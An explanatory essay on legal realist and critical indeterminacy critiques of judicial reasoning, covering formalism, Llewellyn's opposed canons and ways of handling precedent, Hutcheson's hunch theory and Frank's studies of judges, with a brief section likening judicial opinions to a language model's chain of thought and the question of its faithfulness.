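# Legal realist and critical indeterminacy critiques of judicial reasoning, and what they imply for trusting an AI system's stated reasons

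## What were the realists and their critics arguing about?

American legal realism was a movement of law professors, lawyers and judges, at its height in the 1920s and 1930s, who doubted that legal rules explain what courts do. Its best-known members include Karl Llewellyn, Jerome Frank, Felix Cohen and Underhill Moore. They held that statutes and earlier decisions often leave a judge free to rule either way, and that published reasons often rationalize a conclusion the judge had already reached on other grounds. In the 1980s the critical legal studies movement, a loose group of left-leaning legal scholars, extended the first claim, and some of them said that law can justify any result. Other scholars replied that law settles far more than these critics allowed, and Llewellyn himself later argued that experienced lawyers can foresee most appellate rulings.

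The dispute tends to merge three questions: whether the legal reasons settled the answer, whether they caused the judge to give it, and whether anyone could have predicted it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

### A bicycle in the park

Suppose a statute forbids taking vehicles into public parks, and the police charge a woman who rode her bicycle into one. The example goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and Matthew Etchemendy's *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (2021) uses the bicycle version. The case starts in a trial court, where witnesses testify and a judge or jury decides what happened and whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose she admits riding the bicycle, the judge convicts her, and she appeals.

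A federal appellate court works from the record of the first trial and hears no witnesses or new evidence, according to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's website. The person appealing has to show that the trial court made a legal error that affected the decision. Findings of fact generally stand unless they were "clearly erroneous", according to the same site. The appellate court may affirm the decision, reverse it, or remand the case, which means sending it back for further action or a new trial, according to the Judicial Learning Center. Nobody disputes the facts about the bicycle, so the only question in this appeal is the legal one of whether a bicycle is a vehicle within the meaning of the statute.

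The court usually gives its reasons in a written opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a typical opinion has five parts. Here the court would recount the facts, identify the disputed question of law, reason about it, rule on it (say, that a bicycle is a vehicle under this statute) and announce that the conviction stands. The ruling on the question of law is the holding. Other remarks in the opinion, such as that a pram would be treated differently, do not bind later courts.

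A holding matters to people other than the cyclist because it makes the decision a precedent, which later courts treat as a reason, sometimes a binding one, to decide similar cases the same way. Most cases create no precedent, since the parties disagree only about what happened. When a case does create one, courts lower in the hierarchy must follow it. A federal appeals court binds the lower courts in its region. The appeals courts handle more than 50,000 cases a year and the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100, so U.S. Courts describes most appellate decisions as final. A precedent binds lower courts even if the earlier court was wrong, so a trial judge who thinks it absurd to call a bicycle a vehicle must still follow a higher court that did.

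The trial judge can argue about how far the holding reaches. Courts rarely spell out their own holdings in a form that later courts must accept, so later readers have to work them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, but the holding could be a rule about beverages, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A later court may also distinguish a precedent by pointing to a difference in the facts and ruling more narrowly. If the next defendant was pushing her bicycle rather than riding it, the court may have room to acquit.

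A judge may legitimately appeal to more than statutes and precedents. In *Legal Indeterminacy*, the philosopher of law Brian Leiter (1995) sorts legal reasons into four components: the sources of law; the accepted ways of interpreting those sources; the accepted ways of classifying facts (for example, whether a bicycle is a toy or a means of transport); and the logic that takes a judge from rule and facts to a ruling. Leiter lists social policy and morality among the possible sources, though legal philosophers have long argued over whether they belong there. "Doctrine" is a narrower term for the statutes, precedents and accepted rules of interpretation that a judge may cite as grounds for a ruling. Widening the class of legal reasons may not settle more cases, because, as Leiter observes, the "correct" ruling becomes more contestable the further one goes beyond the narrow core.

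### The formalist picture

Formalism is the view that correct reasoning from legal doctrine yields one right ruling in all or nearly all cases, and that judges can and do reach it that way. Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, finds two claims in it. The first is that the legitimate legal reasons justify exactly one outcome, either always or in some large and contested range of cases such as appeals. The second is that the judge can therefore reach that outcome without help from moral or political philosophy. A formalist need not believe that judging is mechanical deduction. Leiter calls that idea "Vulgar Formalism" and thinks nobody today wants to hold it.

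The realists' favourite target was Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School from 1870 to 1895, who introduced the method of teaching law through reported cases. Langdell regarded law as a science with fairly few fundamental principles, which a true lawyer could apply to human affairs with "constant facility and certainty". He compared the lawyer's library to the chemist's laboratory. Joseph Henry Beale, a younger Harvard colleague, added that judges find the law rather than make it, and that every act in a civilized country is either permitted or forbidden. On Beale's view, the question of whether bicycles were allowed in the park already had a right answer before the court ruled.

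Etchemendy, who quotes both men at length, warns against caricaturing them. Beale and Langdell both thought that the rules of the common law (law developed through court decisions rather than statutes) depended on social practice, although Frank accused Beale of believing in a "law in the sky". Beale said outright that those rules change and are imperfect. Langdell did not think that law was easy or that good lawyers were infallible, and he changed his own mind on points of law.

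The picture supposes that the law dictates a ruling in every case that matters, that lawyers can learn what it dictates from books, and that judges follow it. Everyone concedes that these suppositions are idealizations, but the realists thought them too far from the truth to be useful. The picture appealed because, as Etchemendy shows, if the suppositions were true, a single course of study would prepare attorneys to predict how a court will rule and judges to know how to rule.

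Work by the legal scholar Brian Tamanaha raises doubts about how many people ever believed all this. In an account for the Institute for Advanced Study, he describes searching a legal database for the phrase "judicial legislation" in texts from before 1900 and getting nearly four hundred documents. He also came across a complaint from 1881 that it is useless for judges to pile up citations when "everyone knows that another score might be collected to support the opposite ruling", which is a realist argument made some forty years before the realists. Tamanaha later argued, in an essay whose abstract appears in the Legal History Blog's *Tamanaha's Case against the "Formalist Age"* (2014), that some of the frankest remarks came from jurists now regarded as leading formalists. In his account, critics accused the courts of blind formalism for political reasons, the realists embellished the charge,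 and later generations took it for history.

Leiter replies that everyone can agree that some jurists before the realists noticed politics in judging and doubted mechanical deduction. He adds that even if most late nineteenth-century writers were realists, that would have no bearing on how we ought to understand what judges do. The second point seems right. Tamanaha's evidence is a good reason to distrust the phrase "formalist age", but it doesn't change what Langdell and Beale wrote, and the central idea outlived them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* identifies Ronald Dworkin, one of the most influential legal philosophers of the late twentieth century, as committed to the very thesis the realists denied.

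### Settling the answer and causing it

More exactly, law is rationally indeterminate on some point when the legitimate legal reasons fail to justify exactly one ruling. The bicycle case looks like an example. A dictionary will support calling a bicycle a vehicle, but a judge who asks what the statute is for may conclude that it was meant to keep out cars, and both are respectable ways to read a statute. According to Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, the realists were talking mainly about cases that people actually litigate, especially those that go to appeal, where one would expect the law to be less clear. They did not say that all law is indeterminate. Etchemendy has a different doubt, which is that two good arguments for opposite rulings may show only that ordinary lawyers cannot tell which ruling is right. Beale could accept that and still believe that one of them is right.

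Causal indeterminacy occurs when the legitimate legal reasons don't explain why the judge reached one ruling and not another. Suppose a cyclist knocked the judge down last spring, and she would have upheld the conviction whatever the statute's purpose. Her opinion may cite the dictionary, but that is not why the woman lost. Leiter notes that causes other than the legal reasons can still determine the outcome, and he complains that several participants in the debate confused the two kinds of indeterminacy without noticing.

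Doctrine can settle a case without being the reason the judge decides it as she does. Suppose the police charge a man under a statute banning vehicles from the park because he carried in a paperback novel. Doctrine permits only an acquittal. The judge does acquit him, but because he is an old friend, and she would have done the same if he had driven a truck into the park. Her opinion is short and every step in it is correct, but it doesn't explain why she acquitted him. A lawyer who relied on it to predict her ruling in the truck case would be wrong.

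Rational indeterminacy brings causal indeterminacy with it, at least on Leiter's account. If the legal reasons leave two rulings open, they cannot by themselves explain why the judge chose one, so something else must have influenced the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions judgments of fairness and commercial norms, which most realists favoured, and, if those do not settle the matter either, facts about the judge's personality or class. Causal indeterminacy does not require rational indeterminacy, however, because a judge can ignore conclusive legal reasons. Moore, the realist who took behaviourist psychology most seriously, often wrote as if legal reasons had no causal influence, and so paid little attention to whether they settle cases.

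Whether lawyers can predict a ruling is another separate question. If every lawyer in town knows that the judge cycles to work, they may confidently predict an acquittal in the bicycle case even though the statute leaves it open. But a perfectly clear statute is a poor basis for predicting how a judge who takes bribes will rule. A good record of predicting rulings is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the law determined them.

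The argument was also about how much the law leaves open. The legal theorist Lawrence Solum, in the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy*, compares all the results a court could conceivably reach in a case with the results it could reconcile with the law. If the second set has exactly one member, the case is determinate, like the case of the paperback. If it has several members but leaves out some conceivable results, the case is underdetermined. The court may convict the cyclist or acquit her, for example, but no reading of the law allows it to jail the park keeper. If the two sets are identical, the case is indeterminate. A statute that let judges do whatever they liked with anyone found near a park would produce indeterminate cases. Solum counts the reasoning in the opinion as part of the result, which would make strictly determinate cases very rare, but most of the argument is about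 who wins.

A case is easy when competent lawyers agree that doctrine permits only one ruling, and hard when they do not. The strong indeterminacy thesis is that in every case doctrine can justify any ruling. Solum rejects the thesis because it implies that there are no easy cases.

Leiter thinks Solum greatly overstates the importance of the distinction between underdetermined and indeterminate cases. On his view, the law only has to justify more than one outcome to raise a worry about the legitimacy of courts, and the cyclist still has that worry even if the park keeper is safe. That is fair about legitimacy, but the distinction still matters to somebody deciding how much weight to give an opinion, because in an underdetermined case sound legal reasoning still rules out some answers.

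### The same questions about a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text so far. Its developers fit it to an enormous body of writing and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many current models write out their working before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can read much like a judge's opinion, with considerations on either side and a ruling at the end. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that its stated reasons match what in fact produced the answer, so asking whether it is faithful means asking the causal question about a machine. With a sum or a piece of software, a user can often skip that question and check the answer, but this is seldom possible in philosophy. If a model concludes, at length and with good arguments, that it would be wrong to create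 a person whose life is barely worth living, there is no list of known answers to check the conclusion against. The reader has only the argument, and, as with the judge and her friend's paperback, finding no fault in it does not establish that it produced the verdict.

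## How can the same legal materials support opposite rulings?

According to Leiter, the realists' main argument was that lawyers have conflicting but equally legitimate ways of reading statutes and precedents. One text can therefore yield at least two rules, and an honest judge who follows the accepted methods may still have to choose between them. Courts occasionally admitted this. *The Rule of Law in Our Case-Law of Contract* (Llewellyn, 1938) quotes a 1908 New York court on a case in which two lower courts had applied the same recognized rule to the same contract and reached opposite conclusions. The reviewing court remarked that each conclusion had a "well-considered opinion" behind it.

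### Narrow and broad readings of a precedent

Llewellyn (1930), in *The Bramble Bush*, told law students they would meet two doctrines of precedent that contradict each other when applied to the same case. On the strict view, a case is authority only for what the court had to decide. A later court may re-examine the facts and procedure, work out how little was really in dispute, and disregard the rest of the opinion. At the extreme, it confines the case to its particular facts. Llewellyn parodies this with a rule that applies only to "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars", and says such a court has in effect overruled the case without the discourtesy of calling it wrong. On the loose view, the earlier court settled every point on which it chose to rest its decision, even if it spoke far more broadly than the facts required.

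Suppose the court upholds the cyclist's conviction and writes that anything on wheels that carries a person is a vehicle. The police then charge a man on roller skates. The prosecutor reads the case loosely and quotes the sentence about wheels. The defence reads it strictly and replies that the case involved only a bicycle, so the sentence went further than the case required. Llewellyn regarded both readings as "recognized, legitimate, honorable". A judge may use both in one opinion, the strict one to narrow half of the older cases and the loose one to build on the other half.

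He later gave examples from real opinions. A Minnesota judge who welcomed an earlier case treated it as having decided a point that the earlier court had carefully set aside. In a 1925 U.S. Supreme Court case, Justice Sutherland faced an unwelcome precedent and discounted questions that were hidden in the record and that nobody had properly argued.

Llewellyn advised students to read every case twice, once for the broadest rule a friendly court could draw from it and once for the narrowest rule a hostile court could not avoid. Later judges can choose a reading within that range, and more skilled judges can use more of it. Anyone can quote a broad sentence from an old opinion, but showing that the sentence was unnecessary to the decision takes careful analysis, so Llewellyn thought that precedent constrains weak judges more than able ones.

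By 1938 Llewellyn had a list of seven accepted ways to get a rule out of a case. The rule may be the ground on which the court explicitly rested its decision, or any principle necessary to the decision, even if the judge never stated it. It may also be whatever a later court or legal encyclopedia calls the rule, accurately or not; anything the court said in passing; or only what the court put into quotable words. Llewellyn expected lawyers to call the last three bad law, but he argued that courts and lawyers use them anyway, pointing to the "desperate search for quotable language" when somebody has a brief to write.

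### How many rules fit a case?

Lawyers who agree to look only at the facts still have to describe them, and they can do so at different levels of generality, as with the snail in the ginger beer. Herman Oliphant, another realist, wrote about this problem in 1928, and Llewellyn credits him with pointing out that one can generalize from a decision in an unlimited number of ways and claim authority for each. A lawyer can rule out a generalization only when a later court refuses to follow it, or when common sense shows that a court would refuse.

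A small model shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. Suppose a court once convicted a man who rode an electric scooter through the park at night. The case has five features:

- A: the thing had wheels.
- B: it carried a person.
- C: it went faster than walking pace.
- D: it had a motor.
- E: it was dark.

Let a rule be an instruction to convict whenever all the features on a list are present. The list can be any subset of the five features, so there are 2⁵ = 32 rules, including one with an empty list, which would convict everybody. All 32 fit the scooter case. The cyclist rode by day and without a motor, so her case has only A, B and C. A rule applies to her if it requires nothing beyond those three, which is true of 2³ = 8 rules. The other 24 do not apply to her because they require a motor, darkness or both.

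If the court had also acquitted a man who came through the park in a wheelchair at walking pace, a case with only A and B, that precedent would eliminate the four rules that convict him: the one that requires wheels, the one that requires a passenger, the one that requires both, and the one with no requirements. Of the remaining 28 rules, four still cover the cyclist, and all four require speed.

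Two more cases narrow the choice. The court convicts the owner of a motorized delivery cart that sped through by day with nobody aboard (A, C and D) and acquits a gardener who pushed a motor mower at walking pace (A and D).

| Precedents so far | Rules that fit them all | Rules that reach the cyclist | Rules that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric scooter: conviction | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| Wheelchair: acquittal | 28 | 4 | 24 |
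| Delivery cart: conviction | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Motor mower: acquittal | 4 | 2 | 2 |

All four surviving rules require speed, but only two also require a motor. The outcome of the cyclist's case therefore depends on whether a motor is required, which the four decisions so far do not settle.

A further precedent could settle the question. If the court had convicted a daytime skateboarder whose case had only features A, B and C, every rule that fits the precedents would also convict the cyclist. If it had acquitted someone in a case with all three features, no rule that fits would convict her. But this depends on everyone keeping to the same five features. After the skateboarder's conviction, the cyclist's lawyer could point out that the scooter, the cart and the skateboard all had small wheels, which catch in ruts, whereas a bicycle has large ones. If the court accepts wheel size as a sixth feature,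 the precedents no longer settle the cyclist's case.

The number of rules that support a ruling does not measure the strength of the reasons for it. One of the four remaining rules would convict anyone who moves faster than walking pace, including joggers, and no sensible judge would adopt it. At the first stage, 24 rules favored acquittal and 8 favored conviction, but that did not make the odds of acquittal three to one, because a single good reason to think that the legislature cared about speed might outweigh everything on the other side. The model shows only that more than one rule is consistent with past decisions, so anyone choosing among them must also rely on something else.

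A follower of Langdell would answer that this something else is the principle underlying the decisions, which is itself law. Hsin's *Law Without Absolutes* describes the realist reply that lawyers can organize the same reported decisions under incompatible but equally justifiable concepts, and so support conflicting rules. If that is right, an appeal to principle turns a disagreement about rules into one about principles. But this has to be shown for each field of law, because in some fields one principle may fit the cases far better than its rivals. Llewellyn, himself a realist, thought the range of probable rulings was much narrower than the range of possible ones.

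### Opposed canons and vague words

Lawyers can find support for opposing readings of a statute even though its wording is fixed, unlike a "long-established" rule of case law, which a judge may state in three different ways in the same opinion. They interpret statutes using canons of construction, which are traditional maxims about how to read them. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, listed 28 pairs of opposing canons in two columns headed "thrust" and "parry", with legal authorities for both sides of each pair.

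The first pair sets "A statute cannot go beyond its text" against the maxim that a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. In another, the thrust is that plain and unambiguous language "must be given effect", and the parry is that it must not if a literal reading would have "absurd or mischievous consequences". A prosecutor could use that thrust against the cyclist, arguing that a bicycle is plainly a vehicle. Her lawyer could use the parry and ask whether the legislature meant small children on tricycles to be prosecuted.

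Suppose the statute also exempts prams and wheelchairs. The prosecutor can cite the canon "Expression of one thing excludes another" and argue that the legislature listed its exceptions and left bicycles out. The defence can cite the paired canon, which allows a court to treat such a list as examples.

Llewellyn attributed the pairs of opposing canons to a convention that lawyers must argue as if a statute had only one correct reading. He thought a disputed question of law usually has "two, three, or ten" correct answers, so lawyers need a respectable canon to support each. A canon cannot win the argument by itself, so the lawyer who cites it must "sell" the proposed reading by other means, chiefly by showing that it makes good sense of the situation and that the statute's words allow it.

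Vagueness is a separate source of doubt. "Vehicle" clearly covers a car and not a novel, but a bicycle is a borderline case. Hart called this feature of language "open texture". Llewellyn noticed how broadly courts can read such words as a statute ages. They could properly read "vehicle" in an 1840 statute to include a car, or even a hydroplane without wheels, and "dangerous weapon" to include an atomic bomb.

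The realists' argument depended little on vague words, as both Hsin and Leiter point out. Vagueness causes trouble in borderline cases, but conflicting methods of interpretation can cause it even when a word clearly applies. If a statute bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance, which is clearly a vehicle, drives in to collect an injured child, a judge who follows the text has grounds to convict the driver, and a judge who follows the statute's purpose has grounds to acquit. A more precise definition of "vehicle" would not settle which method to use.

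### Choosing and framing the facts

An appellate court usually takes the facts as the trial court found them, but it still has to decide which ones matter and what to call them. Jerome Frank thought this was the most important source of indeterminacy. *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules* (2022) contrasts Frank, who emphasized the judge's power to treat some facts as legally significant and others as not, with realists who located the problem in the reading of statutes and precedents. Since trial judges have this power too, Frank had reason to think that indeterminacy goes well beyond appeals.

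Llewellyn used the term "artifacts" for the description of a case that remains after a court has worked on the facts. A later judge may set aside a precedent with nearly identical raw facts by saying "That was a case of an agency", meaning that one person had acted on another's behalf. Llewellyn saw this as a problem because such a label may already contain the legal conclusion. If an opinion begins by saying that the appellant took her vehicle through the park gate, the judge has already decided the case by using the word "vehicle", even if the reasoning that follows is faultless.

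The court also has to decide where its account of the facts begins. Suppose the cyclist swerved through the gate to avoid a lorry. If the account starts at the gate, she rode a bicycle into a park. If it starts ten seconds earlier, she was escaping a collision. If it starts five minutes before that, she may have been racing a friend through the traffic and so helped to cause the danger. Each account can be true and supported by the same trial record. Legal rules about emergencies and fault may settle how far back the judge should look, but where they do not, the choice of starting point can determine whether the cyclist has an excuse.

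### Sixty-four ways to treat a precedent

In the opinions that one state court issued on a single day, Llewellyn observed 26 ways of handling the court's own precedents, often three to six in one opinion. He called all 26 correct, along with a dozen others that the court did not use that day.

Llewellyn's 1960 book *The Common Law Tradition* lists 64 ways of treating precedent, and he warned that the list was incomplete. *A Study of "The Common Law Tradition"* (Becht, 1962) sets out how he grouped them. Half are ways of following a precedent, ranging from plain obedience, through using the choices that a precedent leaves open, to expanding a rule or changing its direction without openly altering the doctrine. Another 16 are ways of avoiding a precedent: four that Llewellyn considered legitimate, four he considered illegitimate, four that narrow the precedent and four that "kill" it. The remaining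 16 go beyond both following and avoiding. In eight, the court makes a fresh start from old materials, and in eight it enlarges the usual set of sources or techniques.

Becht found the list persuasive mainly because lawyers recognize every item on it, even if few could give an example of each. But the list does not show how often courts use these techniques. In a random sample from Illinois, Llewellyn found 39 simple citations of earlier cases as authority and only 15 uses of any other technique. He checked samples of the simple citations and found them accurate.

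Those figures suggest that courts ordinarily use precedent in fairly restrained ways. But Llewellyn thought a court can change the law while appearing only to follow it, by shifting the meaning of a word or classifying the facts differently. He held that many such small, almost unnoticed changes matter more in the long run than the famous cases.

### Does having a technique make it legitimate?

Llewellyn lists four illegitimate techniques for avoiding a precedent, so a judge can have a familiar way of avoiding one and still be wrong to use it. This weakens his earlier defence of treating a court's passing remarks as the rule of a case. Lawyers search for quotable remarks because the remarks help them win, but this does not show that other lawyers think the remarks ought to count. An advocate may simply hope that a busy judge will not check.

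Sinclair (2006), in *Only a Sith Thinks Like That*, raises a similar objection to Llewellyn's paired canons, which scholars had accepted for half a century without examining them closely. Sinclair argues that each canon has a justification, and that a court should not use the canon when the conditions behind that justification are absent. Two canons that look contradictory may therefore apply to different cases. Sinclair checked the treatises and decisions that Llewellyn cited for the first seven pairs. The case behind "A statute cannot go beyond its text", for example, concerned a presumption that one statute does not encroach on another with a different subject, which is much narrower than the canon as worded. Sinclair also doubts that some of the entries are canons.

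Llewellyn's wording supports some of this. In one pair, the thrust is that punctuation governs when a statute is open to two constructions, and the parry is that punctuation does not control plain meaning. A judge can consistently accept both, because the first applies to unclear statutes and the second to clear ones. The pair on plain language and absurd consequences is a rule with an exception. Counting all 28 pairs as contradictions exaggerates how much freedom the canons give judges.

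The objection is weaker against other pairs of canons. The cyclist's lawyer and the prosecutor disagree about whether the exemption for prams and wheelchairs is a complete list or a set of examples, so neither canon can settle it. An exception for absurd results helps only if judges agree on what is absurd. Sinclair resolves conflicts by asking which canon better serves the legislature's intention, but not every judge accepts that test for every statute. Llewellyn thought that when a court applies an old statute to circumstances nobody foresaw, it should ask what sense the words can now bear. Two judges could therefore agree on when to use each canon and still disagree about whether they are looking for the legislature's intention or for a sense the words can now bear.

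Llewellyn also set limits on when judges could properly use a technique. He wrote that a technique is correct only if the judge uses it to reach what the court sees as a sensible result, so whether its use is proper depends partly on the judge's motive. He added that a degree of reshaping that is proper in an extreme case would be an abuse if judges did it every day. These limits are part of his account of how professional craft narrows the choice, and they depend on judges sharing some idea of what is sensible.

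Leslie Green, a legal philosopher, found a more general difficulty, which Leiter (2009) describes in *Green on Legal Realism and Naturalized Jurisprudence*. If judges can read any statute or precedent in conflicting ways, it is unclear why the law should be indeterminate only in most appeals, since a trial judge or a clerk handling a routine form can use the same methods. The realist argument then seems to prove that no legal source ever obliges an official to decide a particular way, and so that every case is open, which most realists did not claim.

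Green (2021), in *Positivism, Realism and Sources of Law*, suggests that the realists regarded many legal sources as merely permissive, meaning that judges may use them but do not have to, much as an Ohio court may borrow from a New Jersey decision without being bound by it. Policy or justice can outweigh such a source. On this reading, realists can agree that all law comes from identifiable sources while doubting that legal rules explain much of what judges decide.

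Leiter first tentatively suggested that every source may be permissive in principle, but that officials outside the appellate courts do not in fact use the conflicting methods and mostly reach the same results. Many rules therefore work as if they were mandatory. In *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis*, he later gave this answer a firmer basis with a sociological test, under which an interpretation is legitimate if lawyers and judges actually accept it. How far indeterminacy extends is then an empirical question, and the realists' claim about appeals rests on the evidence they gathered in many areas of law. Leiter adds in *What is a realist theory of law?* that the answer will vary from one jurisdiction to another.

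In the case of the man with the paperback, a prosecutor could argue that a novel is a vehicle for ideas, and a dictionary would support that use of the word. No judge would accept the argument, so the case is still determinate on Leiter's test. The bicycle case is indeterminate only if judges would accept both readings of the statute.

This seems a good answer to Green, but it does not refute Beale. Judges' acceptance of a reading does not show that it is justified, as Leiter recognizes when he separates the sociological sense of legitimacy from the philosophical one. Beale can still insist that only one of two accepted readings is right. To refute him, a realist would have to show that both readings are equally well justified, not just that judges accept both.

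## What did the legal realists think actually decides cases?

If doctrine lets the court either convict or acquit the cyclist, something else has to account for the choice. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge whom the realists later claimed as their inspiration, suggested an answer in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He wrote that behind the logical form of an opinion lies a judgment about the worth of competing policies, "often an inarticulate and unconscious judgment". For example, a court can always read an unstated condition into a contract and then reason correctly from it. Holmes thought the court might read the condition in because of a belief about what the community does, an opinion about policy, or simply an attitude that nobody can measure. He suspected that fear of socialism had influenced judges in America and England without their noticing.

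Holmes wanted judges to weigh social advantage openly, and thought that doing so would sometimes make them hesitate where they were now confident. On his account, an opinion that omits the real reason for a decision is incomplete, but that reason is often one the judge could state and defend.

Holmes also argued that people pay lawyers to tell them when a court will use force against them. He imagined a "bad man" who cares nothing for morality and wants only to stay out of jail, and he defined law as the prophecies of what courts will in fact do. He still thought textbook rules were useful, because they condense past decisions into a form that lawyers can remember and use to predict the next one. A rule can help lawyers predict decisions even if no judge ever reasons from it.

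According to Leiter, the realists of the 1920s and 1930s concentrated on community practice and judges' attitudes, and had little interest in Holmes's suggestion about policy.

### From the facts to the opinion

The rationalization thesis is that judges commonly decide on a result first and then publish reasons that did not produce it. Max Radin, a California law professor, argued in a 1925 article that a judge hears the case, decides which way it ought to go, and then looks for a legal category that fits. In his account, which result seems right depends on the judge's training, experience and general point of view, and the hard part is stating reasons that other lawyers will accept.

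That summary of Radin comes from Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas who admitted to working in much the same way. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) recalled leaving university with a "slot machine mind", convinced that a good judge decides by pure reason. After eleven years on the bench, he believed that good judges do, and should, feel their way to a decision in close cases.

Suppose the cyclist's case comes before a judge of this kind. She reads the record, the briefs and the authorities, and thinks about them for several days. At some point she has the hunch, a sense that it would be absurd to convict a woman for pedalling quietly along a path. She still needs a legal ground for that result, so she goes through the available categories until she finds one that will serve, perhaps by reading "vehicle" in this statute to mean a motor vehicle. Then she writes the opinion.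 In it she starts with the purpose of the statute, derives the narrow meaning from that purpose, and ends with the acquittal, although she reached the acquittal first and worked backwards.

Hutcheson limited this description to difficult cases. He decided the plain ones "more or less offhand and by rule of thumb". In a hard case he went through all the available material, including legal authorities, before waiting for the hunch, so he was not describing a judge who ignores the law.

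In one patent trial, Hutcheson announced from the bench that he would wait for a hunch about whether the device was a real invention. The hunch came, he ruled for the patent holder, and he wrote an opinion to support the ruling. Both sides accepted it. Hutcheson presents this as a success for the hunch, but it is weak evidence that the hunch was right, because by his own account the opinion he wrote afterwards won over the lawyer who had no patience with hunches.

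Hutcheson did not think judges who work this way are lying. Once the judge has decided, he wrote, the path that led to the decision "becomes wholly lost to view". A sincere judge might therefore be unable to give a true account of her reasons. He also knew judges of very sound judgment whose decisions were hardly ever affirmed for the reasons they gave.

Jerome Frank, a practising lawyer, thought Hutcheson's description was approximately true of all judges, and he had better evidence than one judge's memory of his own thinking. *Law and the Modern Mind* (Frank, 1930) reports a study by a Professor Tulin of cases in which drunk drivers sped and badly injured somebody. Courts in several states, including Iowa, held that such a driver was guilty of assault with intent to kill only if he actually meant to kill. Courts in Georgia and elsewhere held that recklessness was equivalent to intent. Iowa's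 statute on reckless driving allowed a stiff sentence and Georgia's only a mild one, so by reading the assault statute in opposite ways the courts could give these drivers much the same punishment. Frank concluded that the courts had started from the punishment they wanted, although their opinions read as a disagreement about the meaning of intent.

The pattern of sentences makes that likely. But the courts' real ground may still have been a legal one, because a court may properly consider the penalties for related offences when it interprets a criminal statute. If these courts did so, they had a respectable legal reason and did not mention it.

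### When no category will serve

The hunch account is less clear about what happens when the judge looks for a legal ground and cannot find one. If she rules the way she wanted anyway, doctrine supplies only the wording of her opinion. If she abandons the result she wanted, doctrine has changed the outcome, even though the hunch came first.

Frank allowed for the second possibility. He wrote that judges work backward from conclusions "tentatively formulated", and that rules help a judge check her hunches and also suggest some of them. Hutcheson made a smaller concession. He thought a judge must sometimes "almost invent a category" but can never quite do so, because a new category has to fit among the existing ones.

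Neither of them measured how often judges gave up a hunch because they couldn't find authority for it. Frank quotes a letter by James Kent, a New York judge of a century earlier, who described how he first saw "where justice lay" and then searched the authorities. A technical rule occasionally got in his way, but he almost always found principles to suit his view. That may be because the authorities could support nearly any view. But Kent was one of the most learned lawyers in the country, and the letter is equally consistent with his sense of justice having been shaped by a lifetime of reading those authorities.

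### Frank on the judge's personality

Frank accepted that hunches decide cases and wanted to know what produces them. He thought a judge's individual traits often matter more than any political bias. Earlier critics had pointed to the political and economic prejudices of judges as a class, but Frank found these categories too crude. A judge may, for example, have had an experience that left her well or ill disposed towards plumbers, Southerners or men with beards, and a witness's cough may bring back a painful memory.

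These traits affect the judge long before she asks what the law is. Lawyers know that witnesses misremember and misjudge what they saw. Frank added that the judge is herself a witness to what happens in court, and just as fallible. Her hunch covers the facts and the law together. If she wants to acquit the cyclist, she may come to believe the cyclist's story that a lorry forced her through the gate. A court of appeal usually won't overturn that finding, and the legal reasoning in the opinion can then be sound.

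In *Are Judges Human?*, Frank (1931) added a case in which the judges never saw the witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a sheriff had helped a mob lynch his prisoner. A commissioner took the testimony and gave it to the justices in writing, without comment. The justices all agreed on the law, but five thought it clearly established that the sheriff had aided the mob, while the other three found "not one particle of evidence" that he had joined a conspiracy.

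Frank's figures come from a survey of New York City magistrates in 1914–16. One magistrate heard 546 people charged with intoxication and discharged only one, while another heard 673 and found 531 not guilty. In vagrancy cases, magistrates' discharge rates ranged from 4.5 to 79 per cent. The survey's compiler hoped that the magistrates would learn from the tables comparing them, but the tables proved so disconcerting that they stopped appearing.

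Gaps that large are hard to explain without reference to the magistrates, although some of them may have seen a different sort of defendant. But rulings could still be predicted fairly well by a lawyer who knew which magistrate would hear the case. The two magistrates in the intoxication cases heard 1,219 people between them and convicted 687. A lawyer who always guessed conviction would have been right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for one who guessed conviction before the first magistrate and discharge before the second. Practising lawyers knew that the choice of judge mattered. Frank repeats a Chicago prosecutor's story of going through a list of judges with a defence lawyer, who had a specific objection to one judge after another.

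Frank's pessimism about prediction depends on a stronger claim, that the influences that matter most are too private for anyone else to discover. He thought a biographer would miss them. He also rejected the lawyer Schroeder's view that every word choice in an opinion reveals the judge's hidden motives to a reader trained in psychology. He believed that only the judge could find these influences, and only through searching self-analysis. The magistrates' figures do not test this claim, because they show a difference between judges that anyone could find by counting.

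### Shared responses to types of facts

Other realists agreed that opinions explain rulings poorly, but thought lawyers could often predict the rulings anyway. In 1928, Oliphant pointed out that courts found ways to enforce a promise by the seller of a business not to compete with the buyer, but found ways to invalidate an employee's promise not to compete with an employer after leaving the job. The type of situation explained the difference better than the general rules in the opinions did. A lawyer who noticed the pattern could advise a departing employee quite confidently while paying little attention to the courts' stated reasons.

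Moore looked for something similar in banking. In work published in 1929, he and Theodore Hope tried to relate the outcomes of disputes to how far the parties had departed from ordinary banking practice. Llewellyn also thought judges respond to recurring kinds of situation in ways that other lawyers can learn. Leiter calls this group the "Sociological Wing" of realism and considers it dominant, with Frank as something of an exception.

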